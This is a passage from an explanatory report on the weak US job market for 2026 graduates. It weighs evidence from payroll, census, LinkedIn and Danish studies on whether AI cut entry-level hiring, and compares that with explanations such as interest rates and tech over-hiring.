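It is fairer to compare recent graduates with other young people, and among them a degree still helps. According to Olson, unemployment in early 2026 was 5.6% among recent graduates and 7.2% among young workers without a degree. For an 18-year-old deciding whether to go to college, this difference matters more than the gap between recent graduates and older, experienced workers.

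But graduates' unemployment advantage has been shrinking for a long time. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* puts it at 3.8 percentage points in 2006, 2.4 in 2019 and 1.9 in early 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which uses a 12-month average and a somewhat different comparison group, found a larger gap of 2.5 points in July 2025, close to the record low of 2.4 from March 2024, HR Dive reported. Both series point to a much smaller advantage than graduates had in the 2000s.

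The Cleveland researchers, Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak, also found that in the 1990s unemployed young graduates found jobs much faster than young people who had only finished high school. The graduates' job-finding rate has declined steadily since then, and the difference has almost disappeared. The Cleveland Fed's *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages* (2025) calls this the main reason for graduates' high unemployment.

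If graduates no longer find jobs much faster than people without degrees, their lower unemployment must come mostly from losing jobs less often. That security is valuable, but only once you have a job. New graduates who are still applying need the degree to help them find work faster, and that advantage has mostly disappeared.

NCRC found higher unemployment among Black and Hispanic graduates than among white graduates. The rate for Black graduates reached 12.3% in November 2025 and then fell to 6.9%. A swing that large suggests a small sample, so the exact peak is less reliable than the persistent gap.

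### Few hires and few layoffs

Unemployment can rise because employers lay people off or because they stop hiring. In the United States in 2026, the problem was mostly a lack of hiring, although technology companies had cut 100,000 jobs by May, according to the news site Semafor.

*Class of 2026*, a series of articles by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank, tracks hiring with the government's survey of job openings and turnover. The hires rate is the number of people hired in a month as a percentage of everyone employed. Averaged over 12 months, it fell by about a quarter, from a peak of about 4.4% in the spring of 2022 to 3.3% in March 2026. It was last that low in 2013 and 2014, when the economy was still recovering from the financial crisis.

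The separations rate, which counts people leaving jobs for any reason, fell too, from about 4.0% in mid-2022 to 3.3%. EPI attributes much of this to fewer people quitting. Hires still slightly exceeded separations in 2026, mainly because so few people were leaving, so employment was growing a little. In 2009, separations exceeded hires for months and total employment shrank.

This job market is dull but fairly safe for people who have jobs, and bad for people looking for their first one. When an experienced designer quits for a better job, her employer may promote a junior designer to replace her and then hire a beginner to replace the junior. If she stays, the junior isn't promoted and no beginner is hired. Nobody has lost a job, so the problem barely shows in the national unemployment rate.

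The effect of slower hiring also builds up over the months of a search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of those still looking find work each month. After six months, 18 of every 100 jobseekers are still looking. If only a fifth find work each month, 26 are still looking. People who already have jobs can ignore that change, but the members of a graduating class all have to search at the same time.

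A hiring freeze mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job, while layoffs hurt workers of all ages, including graduates who lose a first job and may struggle to find a second. A freeze therefore fits the odd combination of a 4.2% national unemployment rate and a record gap for graduates better than a general slump would.

EPI found little sign that the freeze was worse in the industries where graduates work. Private education and health services, which employs 21.6% of young graduates, more than any other industry, grew its workforce by 11% between 2023 and 2026. The information sector, which includes software publishing and the media, shrank by 8.5%, but it employs just 2.3% of young graduates. Hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, which relies much more on young people without degrees. In a later article in the series, EPI reported that unemployment had risen over three years for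 young people both with and without degrees.

The turnover survey doesn't record workers' ages, a weakness EPI partly acknowledges. A hospital that replaced ten junior administrators with ten experienced nurses would show steady hiring, so industry totals can't rule out a shift away from beginners. They do show that hiring was slow almost everywhere, and that graduates could have trouble finding work even in industries that weren't declining. Why employers became so cautious, and whether AI or remote work made them more reluctant to hire young people, are separate questions.

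### What employers planned to do

Employers' hiring plans were more positive than the mood at the commencements. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), whose members are college careers offices and company recruiters, asks employers twice a year how many graduates they expect to hire. NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* (2025) reported that employers expected to hire only 1.6% more graduates than from the previous class. According to Whitford (2025), in *Jobs Report*, 45% of the 183 employers surveyed rated the job market "fair", the first time since 2021 that this was the most common answer.

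By the spring the forecast had improved to 5.6%, according to NACE's *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which came out on 27 April, less than two weeks before graduates booed Gloria Caulfield in Florida. NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) reported that about 34% of employers planned to hire more graduates than the year before, 55% the same number and 11% fewer. Those planning an increase mostly cited company growth and the need to train people who can eventually replace senior staff.

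The graduates' fears were probably not just out of date, because employers' hiring forecasts have a poor record. NACE's *Job Outlook 2025* (2024) reported that employers expected to increase hiring by 7.3% for the class of 2025. By the following spring, they had cut that forecast to 0.6%, according to NACE's *Hiring Outlook*. Since the forecast fell by almost seven points in a few months, a four-point rise is weak evidence that hiring will improve.

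The sample is also small. The spring survey had 185 respondents, and the 142 NACE members among them were about a fifth of those eligible, according to La Follette School's *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work* (2026). Companies that belong to an association for recruiting graduates are more likely than most to have graduate schemes. The 5.6% increase also starts from a low base, because it follows two years of job markets that NACE's president called "lackluster".

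The forecast is evidence against the idea that large employers had stopped hiring beginners. IBM, for instance, told Semafor that it was tripling entry-level hiring in 2026 because it would otherwise have no mid-career staff in five years. The outlook for the class of 2027 is vaguer. The University of Florida's *Breaking Down the Data* (2026) summarises NACE's findings for both classes as "stable but cautious" hiring with slow growth.

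### Applications

Students judged the job market more by the responses to their applications than by statistics. Semafor reported that job postings on LinkedIn were getting twice as many applications as in 2022. Vaishali Hireraddi, who was finishing a master's degree in business analytics at the University of California, Davis, had applied to 500 jobs and received two offers, both unpaid. One of the companies said it would pay her once it had enough money.

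Applications per posting rise when there are more jobseekers or fewer postings, but also when applying gets easier, so a doubling doesn't show that jobs became twice as hard to get. Hireraddi used Claude to rewrite her résumé with the right keywords for each job, which takes minutes. If every applicant sends twice as many applications for the same number of jobs, each application is half as likely to succeed, but each person's chance of getting a job is unchanged.

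The experience of looking for work does change. Applicants get twice as many rejections or, more often, no reply. Employers get more applications than anyone can read, so they are more likely to overlook a strong candidate. AI may therefore have made the search more miserable without removing a single job, and a graduate with hundreds of unanswered applications could hardly tell whether jobs had disappeared.

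### Differences by major

Job prospects varied widely by field. Laura Ullrich, director of economic research at the job site Indeed, told Semafor that graduates looking for work in computer science, business and data analytics were struggling the most, while there were still jobs for nurses, therapists and civil engineers.

The New York Fed publishes unemployment by major, based on a larger but slower census survey. In its figures for 2023, 6.1% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed, compared with 7.0% of fine arts graduates and 1.4% of nursing graduates. These figures are too old to describe the class of 2026, but they show how much unemployment varied by major before the job market's latest weakness. Nursing and art graduates at the same commencement could reasonably have felt quite differently about their prospects.

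Job prospects have changed most in computer science. When the class of 2026 chose its majors, computer science was among the fastest-growing subjects and seemed to lead reliably to a high salary. The annual number of degrees more than doubled, as Olson notes, and the graduates entered the job market just as openings became scarcer. With so many more graduates, some would have struggled to find work even if demand had held steady.

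But in the 2023 figures, only about one in six employed computer science graduates were underemployed, meaning they worked in an occupation that needed no degree. That was well below the average for all majors. The typical risk in the field was a long search for a good job rather than permanent underemployment.

Arts graduates, who were prominent among the people booing, had high unemployment before generative AI was widespread, and many creative careers begin with short contracts. Ezra Rosser, a fine arts graduate of the Savannah College of Art and Design, applied for 100 jobs and got an internship. He would have counted as employed in May, but the internship was due to end in July, with no promise of anything afterward. Even so, he told Semafor that he felt lucky to have had AI to experiment with at college.

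### How long a bad start lasts

Research on earlier classes suggests that a slow start can cost graduates much more than a few months' pay. *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (Cline and Kaymak, 2025) cites the two best-known studies.

Lisa Kahn's *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college in a bad economy* (2010) followed white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of national unemployment in the year they graduated, they earned roughly 6% to 7% less at first and were still earning about 2.5% less 15 years later.

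*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), by Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, used a much larger sample than Kahn's, made up of Canadian men. It found that a typical recession, which it defined as a five-point rise in the unemployment rate, reduced graduates' earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. The initial loss was less than 2% per point of unemployment, far below Kahn's estimate, and the larger sample makes this figure more reliable.

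Neither study fits 2026 exactly, because both measured the effect of general downturns and the class of 2026 graduated in a good year by the national unemployment rate. If the two-point rise in graduates' unemployment rate since 2019 had the same effect as a two-point rise in unemployment during a Canadian recession, new graduates' starting pay would be 3% to 4% lower than otherwise, and about half of that loss would remain after five years. This is a rough guess, and the average would include many people who lost nothing and some who lost a great deal. In the Canadian data, graduates who started with the weakest prospects had the largest and longest-lasting losses.

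The Canadian graduates had started at lower-paying employers and caught up mainly by moving to better ones. Moving depends on other companies hiring, and in the spring of 2026 American employers were hiring at the slowest pace in more than a decade, outside the first months of the pandemic. There is therefore more reason to worry about the class of 2026 than the low national unemployment rate would suggest.

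## Has AI reduced the hiring of young workers?

AI has probably reduced hiring for some office jobs, but nobody has established by how much. Since late 2022, employment of Americans in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. The decline came mainly from less hiring rather than more layoffs, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused. The effect wasn't large enough to cause a detectable jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

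### How researchers measure exposure

Economists can't observe which hires employers decided against because of AI, so most of them compare occupations where AI could do a lot of the work with occupations where it could do little.

The most common score for an occupation's exposure to AI comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. A task scores 1 if a language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could alone at least halve the time it takes. It scores 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average of its task scores, so a job with four equally weighted tasks scoring 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would score 0.5. Researchers then usually sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

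These ratings date from early 2023 and don't reflect whether anyone uses AI for the task. Authorising drug refills gets the highest rating, for example, but researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had never seen Claude do it. In 2026 they published an alternative measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half weight.

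Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but the observed exposure of those occupations, based on Claude use, was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Observed exposure is closer to what employers do with AI, but it leaves out the use of other companies' products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

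Scoring occupations also works badly for people who have never worked in one. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) instead score college majors, using the jobs that each major's graduates typically got before generative AI spread.

### The payroll evidence

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

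Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start).

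Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10%. A fall in demand for what these occupations produce should have hurt older workers too.

The fall in employment among young workers is also too small to reduce employment overall. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% in the sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Even among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

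The pattern doesn't depend on software developers, the usual example. Excluding computer occupations leaves it almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms weakens it only slightly. Under five other measures of exposure, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth also falls, by between 10% and 13%.

The most direct evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude's help. In occupations where handing over tasks was more common by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was under 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Working on tasks with Claude's help had no clear relationship with young workers' employment.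 This evidence is suggestive, but people tend to hand Claude routine tasks, and employers may have had other reasons to cut routine junior work.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge gained through practice. New graduates mostly have the first kind. In the payroll records, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many workers in the occupation have degrees.

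Starting salaries for young people showed no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. Employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than offered them lower salaries.

### How employment can fall without layoffs

A group's employment can shrink considerably without anyone being laid off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 work in exposed jobs and another 1,000 work in less exposed jobs. Each year, 300 people leave each group because they quit or turn 26. Employers used to replace all of them, but now they hire 260 people a year for the exposed jobs and 330 for the less exposed ones.

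| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Leave each year | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Join each year | 260 | 330 | 590 |
| Laid off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young workers after three years | 880 | 1,090 | 1,970 |

After three years, young employment in the exposed jobs is 12% lower than at the start and 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. Total young employment has fallen by only 1.5%, or 30 jobs. If that adds 30 people to the 800 unemployed in a local labour force of 20,000 people of all ages, the unemployment rate rises from 4% to 4.15%, a change too small to notice in the monthly statistics.

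The payroll records fit this account. After 2022, fewer people left their jobs across all ages and occupations. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in other occupations, but hiring diverged between the two groups.

The example also shows why a 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of young people's jobs disappeared. Some of the 90 additional workers in less exposed jobs may be people who would otherwise have taken exposed ones. Each of them widens the gap twice, by making the exposed group smaller and the comparison group larger. They have jobs, though they are worse off if they wanted to be market analysts and ended up working in shops.

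A relative fall doesn't require an absolute one. The gap would be the same 19% if the exposed occupations had stayed at 1,000 young workers while the others grew from 1,000 to 1,235. In the ADP records, however, employment in the exposed occupations also fell in absolute terms, which is consistent with the trouble some graduates had finding these jobs.

A general hiring slowdown could produce part of this pattern even if AI had no effect. AI-exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A hiring freeze would therefore shrink their group of young workers more, because that group depends more on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, whose hiring rates differ less between exposed and other occupations.

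### Controlling for trouble at particular firms

Young people in exposed jobs may also happen to work at firms that were struggling for their own reasons. A software company that stopped hiring because its product failed would then look like evidence about AI. The payroll researchers deal with this by comparing different jobs within the same firm. For young workers in firm f, exposure group q and month t, their model has the form:

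log(expected number of workers) = a(f, t) + b(f, q) + c(q, t)

The term a(f, t) takes a separate value for every firm in every month, so it absorbs anything that changes all of a firm's exposure groups by the same percentage. The term b(f, q) absorbs lasting differences in the kinds of staff that firms employ. The term c(q, t) captures the remaining change common to an exposure group across firms.

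Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If both groups fall to 80, the firm's monthly term accounts for the whole decline and the estimated difference is zero. If the exposed group falls to 60 and the other to 80, the exposed group is 25% smaller than the firm-wide shock alone would have made it.

This method can't control for a shock that hits one occupation at many firms, such as accounting work moving abroad. It also gets no information from a firm whose young staff all belong to one exposure group.

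In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) led with a 16% relative decline, estimated with this method. The 19% in the August 2026 version comes from a simple comparison without the firm controls, so the two figures are not comparable. The simple comparison gives a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

The result with firm controls became weaker over the same period. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the researchers improved how they fill these gaps and match titles to occupations. Under the first release's sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5%, down from 11%, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth is about 12% and still statistically significant. Under looser rules, the declines for these two groups are about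 7% and 11%, respectively, and both are significant.

If AI is the cause, it is odd that the most exposed occupations had the smaller decline. The new version therefore gives stronger evidence that young workers in exposed occupations are falling behind, but weaker evidence that this happens within individual firms. In a summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three researchers acknowledge that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much AI is responsible. They write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

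### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was already falling relative to the least exposed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Exposed occupations had done unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by June 2026 the most exposed fifth was about 17 points below its relative position in 2018 and 2019.

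These figures imply a decline of roughly five points a year both before and after ChatGPT, with no obvious acceleration. Job postings are also evidence against a sudden break. The New York Fed concluded in May 2026 that postings for occupations exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT, according to a Korean article on whether AI or the economy caused the fall in entry-level hiring (Lee 2026, *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가*).

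Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a correction after a boom should stop once conditions return to normal. This one continued for more than three years. That is a good argument that the pandemic boom isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that AI is responsible, since another lasting change could have prolonged the decline. They themselves list disrupted education and remote work as other possible causes.

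Adjusting for education changes the estimates the most. Young workers' employment growth was 18 points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of each occupation's workers who have a degree halves the difference to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, which could easily be chance. Adjusting for exposure to interest rates or for remote work changes the estimates little.

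Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates are losing out. If the reason is that AI is good at the work degrees prepare people for, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the reason is something else, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is needed. This is hard to settle with the data because occupations with high and low exposure to AI barely overlap in their share of graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates.

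Among occupations with few graduates, those exposed to AI, such as office clerks and receptionists, also did worse than the others, which suggests that graduates' separate troubles don't explain everything. The fairest reading of the payroll study is a range of about 6 to 19 points, with AI responsible for an unknown part of it.

### Do national data agree?

Compared with the American economy, the ADP sample has too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened after the period began. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the national survey, young workers' employment growth was 2 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a gap that could be due to chance. In the ADP sample, the gap was 13 points.

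The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 21 points in the government survey and 23 in the ADP records. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where exposed occupations grew 25 points faster than the least exposed in the government survey but 7 points slower in the ADP records. These sectors employ about 24% of workers aged 22 to 25 nationally but only 16% of those in the ADP sample.

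Some of the mismatch comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey to reflect immigration. Without the weights, the national gap rises from about 2 points to 5, still far below ADP's figure. The decline is therefore well supported for private-sector offices. Growth in schools, hospitals and government may have offset much of it nationally, but that does little to help people who trained for marketing or finance.

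Employers' official records give a stronger result than the household survey. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper by Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau, uses government data that link employers to their workers. The data don't record occupations, so Tucker compares industries within each state by how exposed their work is to AI. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. The association appears in most sectors.

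The number of young people hired dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, and Tucker attributes most of the fall in employment to this drop. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by the number of young workers employed, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms employed fewer young workers. A firm with 100 young workers that hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40%, and the rate is still 40% if the firm shrinks to 85 young workers and hires 34.

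Tucker also found some evidence that trends in exposed industries had shifted around the start of the pandemic. Higher interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. But when ChatGPT was released, hiring of young people to replace workers who had left fell abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. That sudden drop is harder to explain by a slow trend.

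The immediate drop came too soon for most companies to have reorganised junior work around ChatGPT, which was still new and error-prone in the winter of 2022. If AI caused that drop, it was probably because of what managers expected AI to do.

### Employers that adopted AI

Studies of individual employers can test the AI explanation more directly, because a fall caused by using AI should be largest at employers that use it. The two leading such studies reach opposite conclusions.

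*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) analysed LinkedIn résumés covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of firms but, because they were large, about 16% of jobs in the data.

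In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. The trend in senior employment did not break. Junior employment fell because the adopters slowed hiring, and fewer juniors were leaving than before.

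To rule out trouble at particular firms as the explanation, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, then compared that difference with the same difference at non-adopting firms. The estimate was again about 9%. They also found that tasks AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones.

Companies don't advertise for AI integrators at random, though. A company reorganising to cut costs might invest in AI and stop hiring beginners, even if the AI didn't reduce the need for them. Comparing juniors with seniors doesn't fully solve this problem, because a hiring freeze reduces the number of juniors first. The researchers did check that juniors at adopting firms weren't unusually sensitive to interest rates, and they allowed juniors and seniors to follow separate trends in each industry.

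The 9% decline among adopters also can't be applied directly to the whole economy. If adopters had 16% of junior jobs, the same as their share of all jobs, the decline would equal about 1.4% of junior jobs overall. The figure could be lower if other firms hired the people adopters turned down, or higher if other firms cut junior hiring because of AI without advertising for an integrator.

Like Tucker, they found an effect that started surprisingly early. They suggest that managers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since not hiring someone is cheaper than laying them off later. They can't test this explanation directly. If they're right, and managers overestimated AI, some of the lost hiring could come back.

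In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied Denmark, where they could combine surveys with official records of everyone's job. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They used monthly records up to December 2024 to compare workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots with those that didn't.

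Early-career employment declined in several exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States. But it didn't decline more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even when the employer also provided its own chatbot and training. The estimates rule out a relative drop of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of employment at the encouraging workplaces.

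About 43% of the workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the overall fall. Denmark's total fall was about 0.6 points, so on these figures adoption explains less than a quarter of it and possibly none.

This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause. But if adopters and non-adopters both became reluctant to hire beginners because they expected AI to improve, comparing them would show no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this objection to adoption studies in general, and add that adoption is hard to measure and that firms don't adopt AI at random. The last two objections apply equally to Hosseini and Lichtinger's results, which support those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

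The two studies also define adoption differently. Telling staff they may use a chatbot changes a company less than employing someone to rebuild its work around AI. An employer could easily allow chatbots and still need as many junior workers, so both results could be right.

### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

Studies of unemployment have mostly found little effect from AI. Anthropic compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who had no exposure, using the government household survey that supplies the unemployment rate. The difference between the two groups' unemployment rates barely changed after ChatGPT's release. The method should detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's rate relative to the other group's, so it would detect a white-collar recession but could miss a small effect.

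Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat too, but the survey records no occupation for many people looking for a first job. The researchers therefore looked at how often 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs. About 2% started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, both before and after ChatGPT's release. The rate for exposed occupations averaged 14% lower after the release than in 2022. People over 25 saw no such drop.

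That result is barely statistically significant, and people who weren't hired into exposed jobs may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to college. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how the public sees AI's effects, but this finding agrees with the payroll evidence from an independent source.

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for a broader disruption by tracking the share of all workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the most threatened occupations should have shrunk. The Budget Lab researchers' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings, instead describes a broadly stable labour market. Martha Gimbel, the Budget Lab's director, told Money that AI might make a huge difference in future, but "we currently don’t see any sign" of one across the whole economy.

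This is good evidence against mass displacement up to the summer of 2025, but it can't rule out the narrower problem that graduates complained about. An occupation's share of employment, like the total for a whole industry, can hold steady while experienced workers replace beginners.

Fairlie and Wu ran the most relevant test for the class of 2026 and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment that summer. They argue that 2026 may be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be detectable. They also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to occupations' exposure to AI and to the availability of remote work, and found some evidence of a relationship only for remote work.

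EPI reached a similar conclusion by comparing young graduates with other young people. The graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, yet unemployment rose for both groups over three years, so EPI considers AI unlikely to be driving the weakness in the job market. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of youth unemployment, but weaker evidence against AI adding a smaller effect to a general slowdown. Customer service, one of the most exposed occupations, also employs many people without degrees, so AI could have affected both groups.

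One study, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, did attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to the news site Higher Ed Dive. The economists Rodgers and Kassens compared this with other possible causes, including fewer job openings and the decline of manufacturing.

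Rodgers and Kassens interpret the estimate as a sign that employers who want AI skills may be raising the requirements for a first job, which is different from AI doing young people's work. The estimate is also based on a correlation between unemployment and demand for AI skills, and both could have risen for unrelated reasons.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers answering different questions.

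| Study | Whom it covers | What counts as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 | Occupation's exposure | Employment 19% short of keeping pace |
| Tucker | US workers aged 22–24 | Industry's exposure | Employment down 12% in the most exposed fifth |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior staff at US firms | Firm advertised for an AI integrator | Junior employment down about 9% relative to other firms |
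| Anthropic | US workers aged 22–25 | Observed use of Claude | Job-finding rate down 14%, unemployment flat |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Early-career workers in Denmark | Workplace encouraged chatbots | No difference from other workplaces |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates | Summer 2026 compared with earlier summers | No significant rise in unemployment |

The studies that found a decline mostly measured employment in particular jobs, while those that found nothing mostly measured unemployment or the whole labour market. These findings are compatible, because if a graduate can't get a job as a junior analyst and works in a restaurant instead, employment falls in occupations exposed to AI but unemployment doesn't rise. This would be consistent with the high underemployment among recent graduates, although that problem is much older than ChatGPT.

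Any effect is concentrated among the youngest workers, so a study that includes people in their late twenties will dilute it. In the payroll records, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 points for ages 22 to 25 but only about 5 points, and not statistically significant, for ages 26 to 30. The starting date also affects the conclusion, because the decline seems to have begun long before AI when counted from mid-2020, but counting from November 2022 makes it look as though ChatGPT started it.

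Results also vary between countries. Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono studied records of all Norwegian employers and employees up to March 2025. They found a slight decline for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, too small to be statistically significant, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026). Norway would be a good place to notice an effect, since 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

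The contrast between age groups was much sharper in South Korea. Lee cites Bank of Korea figures showing that young people lost 285,000 jobs between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 94% of the losses were in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. These are raw totals, so the shrinking number of young Koreans may explain some of the difference.

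The Danish records end in December 2024 and the Norwegian ones in March 2025, so neither covers the following year and a half, when AI improved. The ADP records do, and they show that the gap kept widening. By November 2026, Irwin and Brown (2026) were reporting in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects might be appearing as slower hiring across the economy rather than higher unemployment. For now, the evidence that AI has reduced entry-level hiring is strongest for private-sector office work in the United States and weak for young workers as a whole.

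## What else could explain the shortage of entry-level jobs?

Employers had several reasons unrelated to AI to hire fewer beginners. General caution explains much of why hiring slowed across the economy, and remote work is the best-supported alternative to AI as an explanation for why beginners in office jobs fared worst. Interest rates, over-hiring in technology and the growing number of graduates probably each explain a smaller part, while the evidence on offshoring is thin.

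Something that reduces hiring at every level can't by itself explain the shortage of entry-level jobs, because hiring of senior staff rose. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tracked new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. After the pandemic, entry-level hires were 14% to 29% below their earlier level, depending on the country, while senior hires were 5% to 21% above it.

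### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the summer of 2023. When borrowing costs more, companies put off expanding and hire fewer people. This could hurt beginners more than experienced applicants, because a company pays a trainee now and gets much of the benefit years later.

Soon after the ADP payroll study linked young workers' losses to AI, economists at Google blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). Google sells AI, so it has a stake in the answer, but the explanation can be tested. If interest rates were the cause, young workers should have done worst in the industries and jobs most sensitive to borrowing costs, whether or not AI could do the work.

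Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that interest rates affect overall employment but find that they poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Lee Tucker's study of employer records found that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Interest rates probably hurt beginners somewhat, but they leave most of the gap unexplained.

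Construction usually suffers when borrowing is expensive, but it is a poor test of the effect of interest rates in these years because technology companies were paying for so much building. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs linked to data centers have grown by 319,000 more than the industry's general trend since 2022.

### Over-hiring in technology

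Technology companies hired heavily when the pandemic moved work and shopping online, then found they had too many staff. Graduates looking for a first job in software had to compete with the experienced people those companies laid off. If this overhiring explains the shortage, the shortage should be mostly in technology and should fade once companies are back to a sensible size.

Neither prediction fits the evidence well. The gap in the payroll records barely shrinks when technology firms are excluded, so over-hiring can't explain what happened to beginners in other industries. Technology companies were also still cutting jobs years later. They announced 178,450 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 16% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They had had plenty of time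 to correct the hiring mistakes of 2021, so they probably had newer reasons for the cuts. Over-hiring better explains the trouble computer science graduates had in 2023 than the trouble marketing graduates had in 2026.

### Cautious employers

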